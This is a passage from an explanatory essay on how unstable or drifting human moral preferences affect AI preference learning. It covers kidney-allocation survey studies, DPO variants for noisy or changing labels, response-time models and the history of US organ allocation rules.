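Keswani and colleagues next tested how well two kinds of small neural network could predict people's choices. They trained each network on 80% of one person's answers and tested it on the remaining 20%. One kind learns a score for each patient and uses the Bradley-Terry formula, as a simple counterpart to DPO. Its error rate was on average 16 percentage points higher in the least stable group than in the most stable group, and the other kind showed a similar gap.

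They also fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on half of each participant's answers, pooled, following a procedure from *Who Gets the Kidney?*. The gap between the two groups was only 5 points, but the error was higher in every group than with the individual networks. The model's input contained only the differences between the two patients and nothing to identify the participant, so it had to make the same prediction for everyone. This produces errors even for a perfectly consistent person whose views differ from the majority's, which helps explain why the gap between the groups was smaller.

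Keswani and colleagues call these "simple AI models" and did not test a frontier model. A current language model might learn someone's rule from fewer answers, since it already contains a lot of information about how people tend to judge such cases, but no model can predict answers that vary at random.

Suppose someone picks Patient A 86% of the time and the exceptions are random. That rate is roughly the average stability on the hardest pairs in Boerstler and colleagues' second study. The best fixed prediction is always A, which is right 86% of the time. Predicting that the person will repeat their earlier answer is right only 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²).

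A decision aid that always chose A for this person would follow their preference every time and still have a measured error of 14%. An error rate is therefore a poor measure of misalignment unless we know how much of it comes from inconsistency in the answers used for testing. In the least stable group a good deal of it probably does, although noisy training answers also make the models worse. The researchers also grouped people by their inconsistency on repeated pairs, which make up a fifth of the data. Unless they left these pairs out of the error test, which they don't report doing, part of the link between instability and error is automatic, because the contradictions that put people in the less stable groups also raise their measured error.

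Random noise largely averages out in a model of a whole population, but people's errors may lean the same way. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes this point, though it presents only a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, with no new data. If tiredness or stress affects evaluators in unrelated ways, collecting more answers will dilute the effect. But if most evaluators are strained for long periods, and strain pushes their choices the same way, averaging won't remove the effect even when they work independently. In the kidney data, 196 people belonged to the two groups whose entropy fell. If they were taking shortcuts, a model trained on everyone's answers would learn some of those shortcuts as values.

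Some evidence suggests that inconsistent annotators shift the result in a particular direction. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two datasets of human feedback on chatbots. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing any group of people would flip some close majorities, but random noise alone probably wouldn't move the averages that far.

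Removing people who give inconsistent answers can itself introduce bias. If Keswani and colleagues had kept only participants with above-median response stability, they would have excluded 208 of 404 people, and those excluded tended to weigh more features. The resulting model would have favoured the values of people with simple rules.

### Do the errors grow because people change?

If people's preferences drift, a model trained on old answers should get worse with time. Let e be the chance that someone answers against their current favourite, and f the share of pairs on which their favourite has changed since training. A model that learned the old rule perfectly then has an error rate of

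e + (1 − 2e) × f.

With no drift, f is 0 and the error stays at e, so a constant noise rate gives a flat line. If e is 14% and f grows from 0 to 5%, the error rises from 14% to about 18%. But the error would rise just as much if the person's favourites never changed and tiredness pushed e from 14% to 18%, so a rising curve could come from either drift or increasing noise.

Keswani and colleagues trained a separate model on each of the first four sessions and tested it on all later ones. For the least stable group, error rose significantly with the number of questions since training in three of the four models, but not in the one trained on session 2 (p = 0.06).

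Details in the appendix are reasons for caution. The team calculated error rates over batches of 10 consecutive answers. Only 132 people completed five sessions, so the session 4 models had at most 792 separate batches to predict, yet the regression uses 6,117 observations. The batches must overlap, and treating them as independent makes the results look roughly three times as precise as they are. The steepest rise in error comes from the session 4 models, which the team could test only on session 5. The fitted error climbs from about 20% to 29% within that sitting, and sittings lasted about 22 minutes on average, so declining attention seems a more likely cause than a change of values.

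The same regressions allow a better test. If we look only at answers from session 5, everyone is equally tired whichever model makes the prediction, and only the age of the model varies. The published coefficients imply roughly these error rates:

| Model trained on | Error in session 5, most stable group | Error in session 5, least stable group |
|---|---|---|
| Session 1 | 17% | 31% |
| Session 2 | 16% | 28% |
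| Session 3 | 15% | 28% |
| Session 4 | 14% | 27% |

(The calculation assumes 60 answers per session and natural logarithms. The other neural network gives higher errors but similar differences.)

The models trained on the oldest data do 3 or 4 points worse in both groups, which looks like a small drift in how people chose over about eight days. Even with the newest model, the groups differ by 13 points, so most of the extra error in the least stable group does not come from the age of the training data, and retraining the model every session would barely help these people.

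The figures also suggest that answers did not become steadily more random from one session to the next. In the least stable group, the error in predicting each session from the one before stays at 27–28% throughout. One weakness of this test is that session 1 may have produced poorer training data because people were new to the task. That could explain about half of the apparent drift in the most stable group, but much less of it in the least stable group.

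Neither the main paper nor its appendices includes a simulation of people with fixed weights and noisy answers. The controls are attention checks, the removal of answers with extreme response times, and regressions that compare the groups. Without such a simulation, we can't judge how unstable the fitted models would look if nobody had changed.

### Separating noise from change

The data both teams collected could settle part of this question. Birnbaum and Wan (2020), in *MARTER*, study people who choose between gambles, and they separate random errors from real changes by asking each question at least twice in every session. They assume that someone who gives different answers within one short session has made an error, such as misreading a number or pressing the wrong button. If w is the share of repeated questions that people answer differently within a session, and b the share they answer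 differently between sessions, then

share of preferences that changed = (b − w) ÷ (1 − 2w).

Suppose people's answers to the same pair differed 15% of the time within a session and 22% of the time between sessions. About 10% of preferences would then have changed. If the two rates were equal, there would be no sign of change. Boerstler and colleagues' second study and the study by Keswani and colleagues both showed every repeated pair twice per session, so each team could estimate the share that changed, but neither has published the two rates separately.

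If someone is torn over a hard case, thinks it through afresh each time and reaches different answers, the method counts this as error, even though they misread nothing. It also doesn't show why a preference changed. Birnbaum and Wan define a true change as any change in how a person weighs and combines information, including a shortcut adopted out of boredom.

Choices alone don't show whether someone who comes to use fewer features is tired or has worked out what matters to them, a problem Keswani and colleagues consider fundamental. A participant might start out weighing years of life, waiting time, dependents and drinking, and by session 5 decide almost entirely on years of life. She would make the same choices under either explanation. Response times don't help much either, because she would answer quickly in both cases.

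Keswani and colleagues asked participants who finished all five sessions to score how much each feature had influenced them. People with stable answers tended to report being influenced by more features than their fitted models relied on. Someone who had deliberately settled on a simpler rule should have been able to report it, so this is slight evidence that they were taking shortcuts instead. But the difference between the groups was only borderline significant (p = 0.05), and it did not appear when people ranked the features or described their strategy in their own words.

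More choices of the same kind would not help. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person as a combination of what they value and a way of turning those values into actions, which may be biased or careless. They prove that even if we knew everything a person does, any set of values would fit that behaviour when paired with a suitable way of acting. A participant who always gives the kidney to the patient who has waited longest may care about waiting time and choose well, or she may want those patients to suffer and choose wrongly every time.

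Nobody would believe the perverse account, but the person's choices don't rule it out, and neither does a preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the perverse account is about as simple as the sensible one, and that some absurd accounts are simpler than both, such as one in which the person values nothing and happens to act this way. To rule these accounts out, researchers need what they call normative assumptions, which no amount of observation can supply.

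Most people would accept some of these assumptions, such as that they judge better when rested. To test whether fatigue explains why the participant ended up deciding on years of life alone, researchers could bring her back a month later for ten pairs instead of 60. If she weighs four features again, she was probably tired, and her early answers are the better target. If she still uses only years of life, fatigue becomes a poor explanation, although she may just have got used to the shortcut.

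## Training methods for preferences that waver or move

Two variants of DPO deal with answers that change. One gives old answers less weight, on the assumption that people's preferences have since changed. The other keeps every answer at full weight and corrects for the share that people probably got wrong. Keswani and colleagues suggest the first for legitimate changes of mind and the second for inconsistency, but engineers have to know which they are facing, because neither method can distinguish the two. The methods can give opposite results on the same data.

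### Giving old answers less weight

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, start from a Bradley-Terry model whose scores can change over time. If r(A, t) is the score of response A at time t, then

P(A preferred to B at time t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A, t) − r(B, t)))).

They don't try to model how the scores move. They estimate only the present scores, and shrink the influence of each comparison according to its age:

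loss = sum over all comparisons of γ^age × (ordinary DPO loss).

The ordinary loss is −ln P(the preferred response wins). DPO scores a response by how much more likely the trained model is to produce it than the starting model was. The discount γ, which lies between 0 and 1, reduces a comparison's weight as it ages. At γ = 0.95, a comparison loses half its weight in about 14 time steps, and as γ approaches 1 the method becomes ordinary DPO.

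Son and colleagues prove an upper bound on regret, which is the reward the trained model loses compared with the best model for people's current preferences. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

d × √B ÷ n^(1/4),

where n is the number of comparisons, d the number of features, and B the total distance that the preference weights travel over the period. Four times as much drift doubles the bound. Halving it takes 16 times as many comparisons, whereas standard results for fixed preferences need only 4 times as many. The proof covers models that score responses by a weighted sum of features, and it requires a minimum amount of data in every time step. It also assumes that B is known, because the discount depends on it: over T time steps, γ = 1 − √(B ÷ (d × T)). With eight features, 100 steps and a total distance of 2, this gives 0.95. Nobody knows B for a real group of people.

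All the drift in the experiments is simulated. Accuracy here means the share of held-out pairs that the model ranks in line with the latest preferences.

| Data | How the preferences drift | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial problem with 8 weights and 20 comparisons in each of 100 steps | The weights rotate during the middle third | Over 80% accuracy for discounts from 0.5 to 0.97; ordinary DPO does clearly worse |
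| Survey questions about global issues | Answers slide from American opinion to German, Japanese or Brazilian opinion | Over 60%, against about 55% for ordinary methods |
| General chatbot responses (UltraFeedback) | One automatic scoring model replaces another at step 51, 66 or 81 | Up to about 20 points better when the switch comes late and most labels change |
| Anthropic's helpful-harmless data | A helpfulness score gives way to a safety score | Over 10 points better under gradual change |

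The last three experiments used Llama 2, a language model from 2023. Son and colleagues also tried adding the time step to the prompt without changing the loss function, but this made no real difference.

The simulated shifts are much larger than those in the kidney surveys. The researchers kept only survey answers on which the two countries differed by at least 20 percentage points. On UltraFeedback, discounting did no better than ordinary DPO when 70% or fewer of the labels were flipped. With the helpful-harmless data, the researchers also used the date of the simulated change to set the discount, and an engineer working with real people would have to guess that date.

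### Correcting for flipped answers

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that preferences stay put and that some answers are simply recorded the wrong way round. Every comparison has the same chance ε of such a flip, which must be below one half. Their method replaces the DPO loss with

[(1 − ε) × loss for the recorded answer − ε × loss for the opposite answer] ÷ (1 − 2ε).

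Let L be the loss on the true answer and L′ the loss on its opposite. The bracket equals (1 − ε)L − εL′ when the record is right, which happens with probability 1 − ε, and (1 − ε)L′ − εL when it is wrong, which happens with probability ε. On average the L′ terms cancel, leaving (1 − 2ε)L, so dividing by 1 − 2ε gives exactly the loss on clean data.

Label smoothing, an older remedy, has a plus sign where this formula has a minus. It makes the model less confident in every answer, while the corrected loss makes the model more confident, on the assumption that the true preferences were more clear-cut than the noisy record of them.

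According to Chowdhury and colleagues, the correction needs roughly 1 ÷ (1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as DPO needs with clean answers, where ε is the flip rate. So 300 answers are equivalent to about 192 clean ones at a flip rate of 10%, 108 at 20%, and 12 at 40%.

In their first experiment, the researchers trained a small language model to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using an automatic sentiment classifier to supply the true preferences. They flipped 40% of the 10,000 training comparisons at random. Ordinary DPO's average reward fell from 0.99 on clean data to 0.88 on the flipped data. Also on the flipped data, label smoothing reached only 0.83, while the corrected loss reached 0.99.

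In their second experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues used human answers from the helpful-harmless data, where the flip rate is unknown. They tried four values for the rate and got the best results with 10%. For the larger of two models, with GPT-4 as the judge, ordinary DPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 45.8%, and the corrected loss improved it by 51.2%. The gain is useful, but it doesn't show that 10% of the answers were mistakes, since a correction that makes the model more confident might help for other reasons.

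A uniform flip rate describes the kidney answers badly. Flips at a uniform rate would appear on easy pairs too, but Boerstler and colleagues' participants were almost perfectly consistent on those. So ε can hardly have exceeded 1%, and at that rate the correction changes almost nothing. Participants were otherwise inconsistent only on close calls, which the Bradley-Terry formula already allows for. In the larger survey by Keswani and colleagues, instability was about 6% even on the easiest pairs, so true flips could have been more common there.

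### One person's 300 answers

Son and colleagues found that their method matched ordinary DPO when there was no drift, and concluded that using it does no harm when an engineer is unsure. This depends on how much data there is in each time step. The number of equally weighted answers that would give the same precision is

(sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights),

which for a long series comes to (1 + γ) ÷ (1 − γ). If every answer is its own time step and γ is 0.95, that is 1.95 ÷ 0.05 = 39. Someone who completed all five sessions of the kidney survey gave 300 answers, and discounting them at this rate leaves the information of 39.

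The language-model experiments had at least 100 comparisons per step. Discounting by 0.95 left them with the equivalent of about 3,850 comparisons out of 10,000, which was evidently enough. With one person's answers, the time step matters as much as the discount. If each kidney session counts as one step, a discount of 0.95 preserves the equivalent of 298 answers, but the oldest session keeps 81% of its weight, so the method would barely respond to a change of mind.

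Two hypothetical people illustrate how much the remedies differ. In a certain kind of case, the first picks patient A 80% of the time. After 200 answers she changes her mind and picks B 80% of the time. The second has a steady, slight preference for A and picks A 55% of the time.

| | All answers equal | Discount of 0.95 per answer | Correction for 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| She now favours B | Estimates 60% for A, so chooses A | Estimates 20% for A, so chooses B | Estimates 67% for A, so chooses A |
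| He has always leaned to A | Wrongly chooses B about 4% of the time | Wrongly chooses B about 26% of the time | Wrongly chooses B about 4% of the time |

Only discounting recovers her current preference. The flip correction treats her last 100 answers as mistakes, which makes the model more confident in the view she has given up. In his case, discounting loses 87% of the useful information and makes a wrong choice about six times as likely.

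The correction also never changes which patient comes out ahead in a single kind of case. It adjusts only the strength of the modeled preference for one patient over the other, so a kidney algorithm that always picks the higher score would decide this case as before.

The two methods can be combined, but each reduces the effective number of answers, and the reductions multiply. If 20% of answers are flips, the 39 effective answers carry about as much information as 14 clean ones.

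Discounting older answers also goes wrong if people answer worse as they tire. With a discount of 0.95 per answer, the last 20 answers carry 64% of the weight. In the kidney survey, these would be the final third of the last sitting, when attention was probably lowest.

### What response times add

Response times might help with the diagnosis, since they take no extra effort to record. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) builds on the drift-diffusion model from psychology. In this model, evidence for two options builds up noisily in a person's mind until it reaches the threshold for one of them, and the person answers. The "drift" is the average speed at which evidence accumulates within one decision, not a change in preferences over months.

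If v is the strength of the preference and b the threshold, the probability of choosing A is 1 / (1 + e^(−2bv)), which is the Bradley-Terry formula again. Only the product of b and v can be estimated from choices alone, so someone who picks A 65% of the time may have a weak preference and answer carefully, or have a stronger preference and answer hastily.

Echenique and colleagues use response times to average the preferences of anonymous evaluators who each answer only once. Suppose 70% of them mildly prefer A and 30% strongly prefer B. A may win most of the choices even though the average strength of preference favours B. Because people with strong preferences answer faster, response times provide information about strength that is missing from the choices. The method gives each choice a weight that depends on its response time, and estimates the threshold from the spread of response times.

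They tested it on simulated data and on 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. With 5,000 answers, the estimated direction of the average preference had a similarity of about 0.998 to the target (1 would be perfect), compared with 0.993–0.994 for choices alone. The improvement was consistent, but choices alone left little room for it. The target in that test came from models of each person's choices, and the test did not examine changes over time.

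The same model could in principle separate tiredness from a weakening preference by using response times. Suppose a person picks A over B 78% of the time. If fatigue halves her threshold, she picks A 65% of the time and her average response time falls by nearly three quarters. If the strength of her preference halves instead, she also picks A 65% of the time, but her average response time rises by about 9%, making it four times as long as in the fatigue case. If she changed her mind completely, she would pick B 78% of the time, at her original speed.

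Nobody has tried this method on the kidney answers. The published version assumes that everyone shares one threshold, so it would mistake a tired person's quick answers for strong preferences. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that caution may vary between people and over time. The kidney survey gives some reason to worry about this, because participants with unstable answers and unstable models responded faster than those with unstable answers and stable models. Treating speed as a sign of conviction would therefore give more influence to the least consistent participants.

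### Updating during use

Both variants of DPO train on a fixed data set, whereas online learning updates its estimate of a person's preferences after every interaction. *PREFER* (Roy, Capponi and Goyal, 2026) uses online learning to summarise product reviews. The system keeps a weight for each of ten themes that reviewers write about and picks review sentences to match the weights. The user then scores the resulting summary. If the score is above the user's recent average, the system raises the weights of the themes in that summary, and if it is below, the system lowers them.

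To simulate drift, Roy and colleagues gradually moved an artificial user's interest from one theme to another. The estimates of that interest lagged behind the change. A version that always showed the best-matching sentences adapted poorly, because it kept showing sentences that fit the old interest and so gathered little evidence about the new one. Choosing sentences partly at random worked better.

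In the study, 61 human participants preferred summaries tailored to a given scenario in 69.9% of comparisons. That test measured whether the summaries were useful but did not follow anyone's preferences over time, and the researchers had written the scenarios themselves. The updating still helped when they checked it with scores generated in other ways, including by a separate language model, but the average gains were between 0.002 and 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1.

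The result about randomness also matters for moral decisions, because a system that always acts on its current estimate of someone's values may never see evidence that those values have changed. An unwanted sentence about packaging does no harm, but a hospital would not give a kidney to a patient its doctors wouldn't have chosen just to find out whether their views have changed. In such settings, the system has to explore by asking about hypothetical cases.

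Of these studies, only the one by Keswani and colleagues followed real people's moral preferences over time, and it did not test discounting or the flip correction on the data it collected. The methods for handling changed preferences have therefore been tested mostly on changes that their designers created.

### Asking people about their changed answers

The easiest addition to a survey is to repeat questions within and between sessions, as Birnbaum and Wan do. The repeats help set the two numbers that the training methods lack, the flip rate and the discount. If people answer 15% of repeated questions differently within a session, and slips are the cause, the flip rate is about 8%, because either answer could be the slip. Any extra disagreement between sessions can guide the choice of discount.

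Repeating questions reveals changes in preferences much better for groups than for individuals. To tell a 15% rate of disagreement within sessions from a 22% rate between sessions, a researcher would need roughly 480 repeated questions of each kind. In the kidney survey by Keswani and colleagues, each participant who finished supplied 30 within-session repeats, and all 404 participants together supplied more than 7,000. A hospital could use repeats to estimate how much its patients' views drift in general, but an assistant serving one patient could not work out from repeats alone whether her views have changed.

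With an individual, it makes more sense to ask about inconsistent answers. Keswani and colleagues suggest that when someone keeps weighing many features and answering inconsistently, a system might follow their current preferences and also point out the inconsistencies. Suppose a participant chose A in March and B in September, and the system shows her both answers. If she says she has changed her mind, the system should stop counting the March answer. If she says one answer was a slip, the system can delete it. If she says the case is too close to call, the system should keep both answers and break the tie fairly.

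Asking people to confirm every choice would achieve much less. Boerstler and colleagues' participants hardly ever changed an answer when asked to confirm it. People notice that their answers disagree only when they see two of them side by side.

Such a question puts some pressure on people to look consistent. A participant who was torn in both months may pick the later answer because having developed a view seems more respectable than having none. Neutral wording would help, as would an option to say that the two patients are equally deserving.

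Keswani and colleagues want to collect people's reasons for their choices, along with their comments on a system's goals, methods and outputs. One reason can settle more than one case. If someone explains that she no longer counts drinking against a patient because she now sees addiction as an illness, a system can drop that feature everywhere, while learning this from pairwise comparisons would take dozens of answers.

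However, people's reports about themselves are imperfect evidence. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's participants traced few of their reversals to reflection or discussion, but some may have changed their minds for reasons they couldn't name, and others may have made up a reason afterwards. A reason is most convincing when it predicts the person's later choices, which a researcher can check with a few new cases.

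### Norms instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are the wrong target. A ranking of options leaves out the values and reasons behind it. Some values may also be impossible to put on one scale. If so, a person torn between them isn't making an error, and no formula with a single score will represent her properly. Theories of rational choice also cover only how to pursue preferences consistently, not which preferences are acceptable.

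One proposal is to align AI systems with normative standards that suit their social roles, and to have everyone with a stake in a system help negotiate its standards. People already judge professionals this way. A good transplant coordinator follows rules that doctors, patients and the public could accept for someone in her position, rather than the public's average wish or the wishes of whichever patient spoke to her last.

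Negotiated rules handle noise well because they don't change when a respondent answers differently out of tiredness, and nobody has to guess how often answers flip at random. A norm can also specify which of a person's preferences to follow, for example by requiring an assistant to act on a user's latest considered decision.

One objection is that norms change too. In the Norwegian surveys by Bringedal and Isaksson Rø, doctors who took a side had become more willing by 2021 to let patients' responsibility for their disease affect access to transplants. A standard negotiated in 2008 might not have won agreement in 2021. Norms usually change more slowly than survey answers, but an outdated norm can do more damage because it applies to every case.

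Norms make the static-target assumption easier to see, though they do not remove it. A written standard has a date, a text and usually a stated justification, so people who disagree with it know what to challenge. Fitted weights have none of these unless someone adds them. The negotiation over a standard also needs its own rules about who takes part and what triggers a revision, or the standard will reflect the views of whoever was involved when it was written.

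### How developers revise their principles

AI companies already train their models partly on written principles, which they revise over time. In May 2024, OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and it has updated the document several times since. In August 2025, it reported that it had surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world and compared their views on model behaviour with the Model Spec. OpenAI found that they largely agreed with the document, and it changed the text in response to some of the disagreements.

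The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023 was mostly a list of principles. In January 2026 it released a much longer one that explains the thinking behind its instructions. Anthropic says that parts of the new text will probably look mistaken in hindsight and that it intends to keep revising it. Also in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on them. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result, and later added one of the principles, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3.

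These documents are explicitly provisional, unlike a reward model fitted once to a set of comparisons. The consultations behind them are less of an advance because each was done only once, so it could show what people thought that year but not which of their views were settled. Asking the same panel some of the same questions every year would help show which views last, but OpenAI and Anthropic would still have to decide which changes to adopt.

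## Organ allocation: fixed weights and changing public values

AI companies have been revising written principles for only a few years. American kidney medicine has been doing so for more than sixty, and in that time it has dropped patients' social worth and race as factors in who gets treatment. Nothing in the allocation decisions showed that either practice was wrong, so a model trained on them would have reproduced both.

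### The Seattle committee

Until 1960, chronic kidney failure was almost always fatal. That year, doctors in Seattle began implanting a shunt that let them repeatedly connect a patient to a dialysis machine. University of Washington Magazine's *UW dialysis innovation remains a life-saving loophole* dates the world's first dialysis centre outside a hospital to January 1962. Treatment was very expensive, and far more people needed it than the centre could take.

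A committee of seven, appointed by the local medical society and hospital council, chose among the applicants. Doctors had already screened out anyone medically unsuitable, so the members had to decide on nonmedical grounds. According to Policywise's *The evolution of medical ethics committees*, their criteria included marital status, net worth, occupation and potential to contribute to society. The Los Angeles Times' *Questions of Life and Death* reports that applicants had a better chance if they were churchgoing men with steady jobs, wives and small children, and a worse chance if they were women, people of colour, unmarried, or unusual in almost any way.

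*Life* magazine made the committee famous in November 1962, and critics followed. A 1968 article in the UCLA Law Review said that "the Pacific Northwest is no place for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys." In 1972 Congress extended Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, to people with kidney failure, which ended the need for the committee, according to NephJC, an online journal club for kidney specialists. Northwest Kidney Centers, the organisation that grew out of the Seattle centre, says that such a committee would surely cause controversy today, and that many historians trace modern bioethics to the dilemmas the original raised.

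The 1972 law is weaker evidence of moral change than it may seem. Savage and Browne, in *Dialysis rationing and the just allocation of resources*, treat it as the end of an era when access depended partly on judgments of social worth. But Congress ended the shortage by paying for more dialysis, which didn't require deciding whether the committee had chosen fairly. Transplants are a better test because organs are still scarce. The scoring system that now ranks Americans waiting for a lung gives no points for employment, marriage or income.

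### Race and waiting time

The second reversal concerns the formula doctors use to estimate how well the kidneys work from the level of creatinine, a waste product, in the blood. AP's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) explains that in 1999 a new version of the formula adjusted Black patients' results, based on some small studies and a false theory about creatinine. The adjustment made their kidneys look healthier than they were, which delayed diagnosis and referral for a transplant.

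The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the US rules for allocating donated organs, later dropped the race-based estimate. On 5 December 2022, its Board voted unanimously to correct the waiting times of affected candidates, starting on 5 January 2023 (OPTN, 2022). Hospitals had to search old medical records for Black patients who would have qualified earlier under a race-free formula and credit them with the lost time.

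HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026) summarises a study of the policy's effects by Khazanchi and colleagues. By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received a correction, with a median of 1.7 years. The transplant rate among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began, then declined slowly, at the same pace as the rate among other candidates. The rate among other candidates did not change significantly when the policy began, perhaps partly because the overall transplant rate was rising. If the number of kidneys were fixed, moving some people up the list would move others down. AP adds that fewer than one in three Black candidates got a correction, possibly because some hospitals lacked the resources to search old records.

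Asking people how much waiting time should count would not have exposed this problem. In the kidney surveys, "years on the waiting list" is just a number next to each patient. Someone who firmly rejects race as a criterion could give waiting time a heavy weight, and a system that applied that weight to real waiting times would then have included a racial adjustment. Most participants in the study by Freedman and colleagues did not consider race an acceptable basis for priority. The correction therefore seems to reflect a discovery that waiting time did not measure what people thought it did, rather than a change in their values. A system can fail in this way even if its weights are right and its users' preferences never change.

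### How the lung score turns values into points

In 2023, OPTN began ranking lung transplant candidates by a composite allocation score. It calls the general approach continuous distribution because each candidate gets a total on one scale instead of a place in a series of separate categories. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* lists the score's original and current weights.

| What earns points | Share of points before May 2026 | Share now |
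|---|---|---|
| Risk of dying within a year on the waiting list | 25% | 23.6% |
| Expected survival over five years after transplant | 25% | 23.6% |
| Blood type, antibodies or height that make a match hard to find | 15% | 14.2% |
| Being under 18 | 20% | 18.9% |
| Having once donated an organ | 5% | 4.7% |
| Short distance between donor and transplant hospitals | 10% | 15% |

These are moral weights, even though most of the rows look medical. Raising the second weight relative to the first would favour people likely to live longer with new lungs over people likely to die soon without them. Only the points for past donors reward something a person did, so the score retains a little of the kind of judgment the Seattle committee made. Most people would probably accept these points, since they repay a gift of the same kind and don't depend on a person's general merit.

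Doctors and statisticians can estimate survival, but they cannot measure how much it should count against youth or distance. To help set such weights, OPTN has run exercises in which people compare attributes in pairs and say how much more one matters than the other. The method, called the analytic hierarchy process, converts these ratios into percentage weights. With only two attributes, someone who thinks urgency matters three times as much as distance gives urgency 75% of the weight and distance 25%. Patients, families and transplant staff could take part, but participants volunteered, so their average weights may not match the public's. The results were only advisory for OPTN's committees.

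For kidneys, OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata Update* describes work that began with a concept paper in 2021 and a request for feedback in 2022. By October 2023, the Kidney Committee was working with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to adjust the weights in the planned score, using simulations to check transplant rates for children, access for patients who are hard to match, and how far organs would travel (OPTN, 2023). Simulating outcomes can correct for a weakness of preference surveys. People may sincerely support a weight without knowing what it will do, and then reject it when they see who would get fewer transplants.

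### Changing one number

Early results of the lung score were good. OPTN reported a 16% rise in the transplant rate after one year, and the review *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026) also found lower mortality on the waiting list. But more organs were going to people out of the official order. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN, linked this increase to the new score, based on a preliminary analysis that showed a correlation.

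In response, the Board raised the weight on distance from 10% to 15% in an emergency vote on 20 November 2025. It cut every other weight by the same proportion, so distance now counts about 59% more relative to any other factor. Suppose a distant candidate leads a nearby one by 7 points on everything except distance, where the nearby candidate earns 90% of the available points and the distant one 30%. Under the old weights, the nearby candidate gains 6 points from distance and loses by 1. Under the new weights, the distant candidate's lead shrinks to 6.6 points, the nearby candidate gains 9, and the lungs go to the nearby one. (The Board also changed the curve that converts miles into points, which this example ignores.)

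The vote was 30 to 2. According to OPTN (2025), the specialist Lung Committee had unanimously expressed discomfort with changing the score at that time, partly because out-of-sequence allocation had already fallen almost to its earlier level. The committee still voted 9 to 0, with 3 abstentions, that this was the most responsible version if the Board insisted on acting. In its simulations, weights above 15% were associated with more deaths on the waiting list, and the change affected short patients particularly strongly.

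The Board's resolution let the change take effect before public comment, which was to follow within six months. The change expires after twelve months unless the Board adopts or replaces it. The case for skipping prior comment looks weak in hindsight. OPTN (2026) shows the change still awaiting implementation in February, and it took effect only on 7 May 2026, more than five months after the vote. At the November meeting, the Board was also preparing a 30-day comment period for a different policy, and there was time for several periods of that length before the lung change took effect.

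When comments opened, directors of lung programmes in California and Washington asked OPTN to suspend the change, which they said would harm candidates across the country. The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, also campaigned against it. One commenter, an employee of an OPTN member institution, criticised the change on 24 May but partly withdrew the criticism on 5 June after reading other people's comments, arguing that a heavier weight on distance might discourage hospitals from letting patients become extremely ill before a transplant. These two comments show when one person's view changed and the reason they gave, which the kidney surveys could not capture.

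### The stalled kidney score

The kidney version never reached a vote. HRSA ordered a pause on all new continuous distribution work from 1 July 2025, until OPTN had dealt with out-of-sequence allocation. The agency said it wanted new rules to be based on reliable data and fair to all patients. At the Kidney Committee's meeting that month, one member objected that OPTN could do both at once, and the chair described the project as shelved for now (OPTN, 2025).

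In November 2025, OPTN (2025) still listed the kidney score project as paused and gave no date for resuming it. HRSA (2025) had meanwhile asked for a plan covering the next organ to get such a score, such as the heart. HRSA's *A Year in Review* says the pause lasts until OPTN completes its corrections. The kidney score is therefore best described as a suspended proposal, and US kidneys still go to patients under the older rules.

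Those rules also contain moral choices. The 20% of donated kidneys with the best expected function go first to the 20% of candidates with the longest expected survival. The Kidney Committee considered matching by longevity more widely and decided against it. It has also discussed offering hard-to-place kidneys to people who have waited less time, because long dialysis can make a patient less suited to a medically complex organ. Waiting longer would then lower a person's priority for some kidneys, which is presumably the opposite of what most survey participants intend when they favour the patient who has waited longer.

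### Laypeople's weights in a simulated exchange

Freedman and colleagues gave members of the public a larger role than OPTN does. They first asked 100 people to name four things a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four it ought not to. The things people most often said it should consider were age (80 mentions), health behaviour such as drinking (53) and general health (44). The question included age as an example, which probably inflated its count.

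Participants raised some of Seattle's criteria again without prompting. Eighteen people wanted the policy to consider dependents, while five wanted it to ignore them. The split was nine to four for criminal record and seven to three for contribution to society. The numbers are small, but transplant institutions seem to have rejected social worth more firmly than the public has. Later kidney surveys described patients by their dependents, working hours and violent crimes, so participants could weigh criteria that OPTN's lung score leaves out.

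For the main survey, the researchers kept only the three most popular categories and gave each two values: age 30 or 70, one drink a month or five a day, and either skin cancer in remission or no other major illness. This made eight kinds of patient and 28 possible pairs, and each of the 289 participants judged all 28. The Bradley-Terry scores, scaled so that the top patient scores 1, were as follows.

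| Patient | Score |
|---|---|
| 30, rarely drinks, healthy | 1.000 |
| 30, rarely drinks, past cancer | 0.236 |
| 30, drinks heavily, healthy | 0.103 |
| 70, rarely drinks, healthy | 0.070 |
| 30, drinks heavily, past cancer | 0.036 |
| 70, rarely drinks, past cancer | 0.024 |
| 70, drinks heavily, healthy | 0.011 |
| 70, drinks heavily, past cancer | 0.003 |

On this scale, the probability of choosing one patient over another is the first score divided by the sum of the two.

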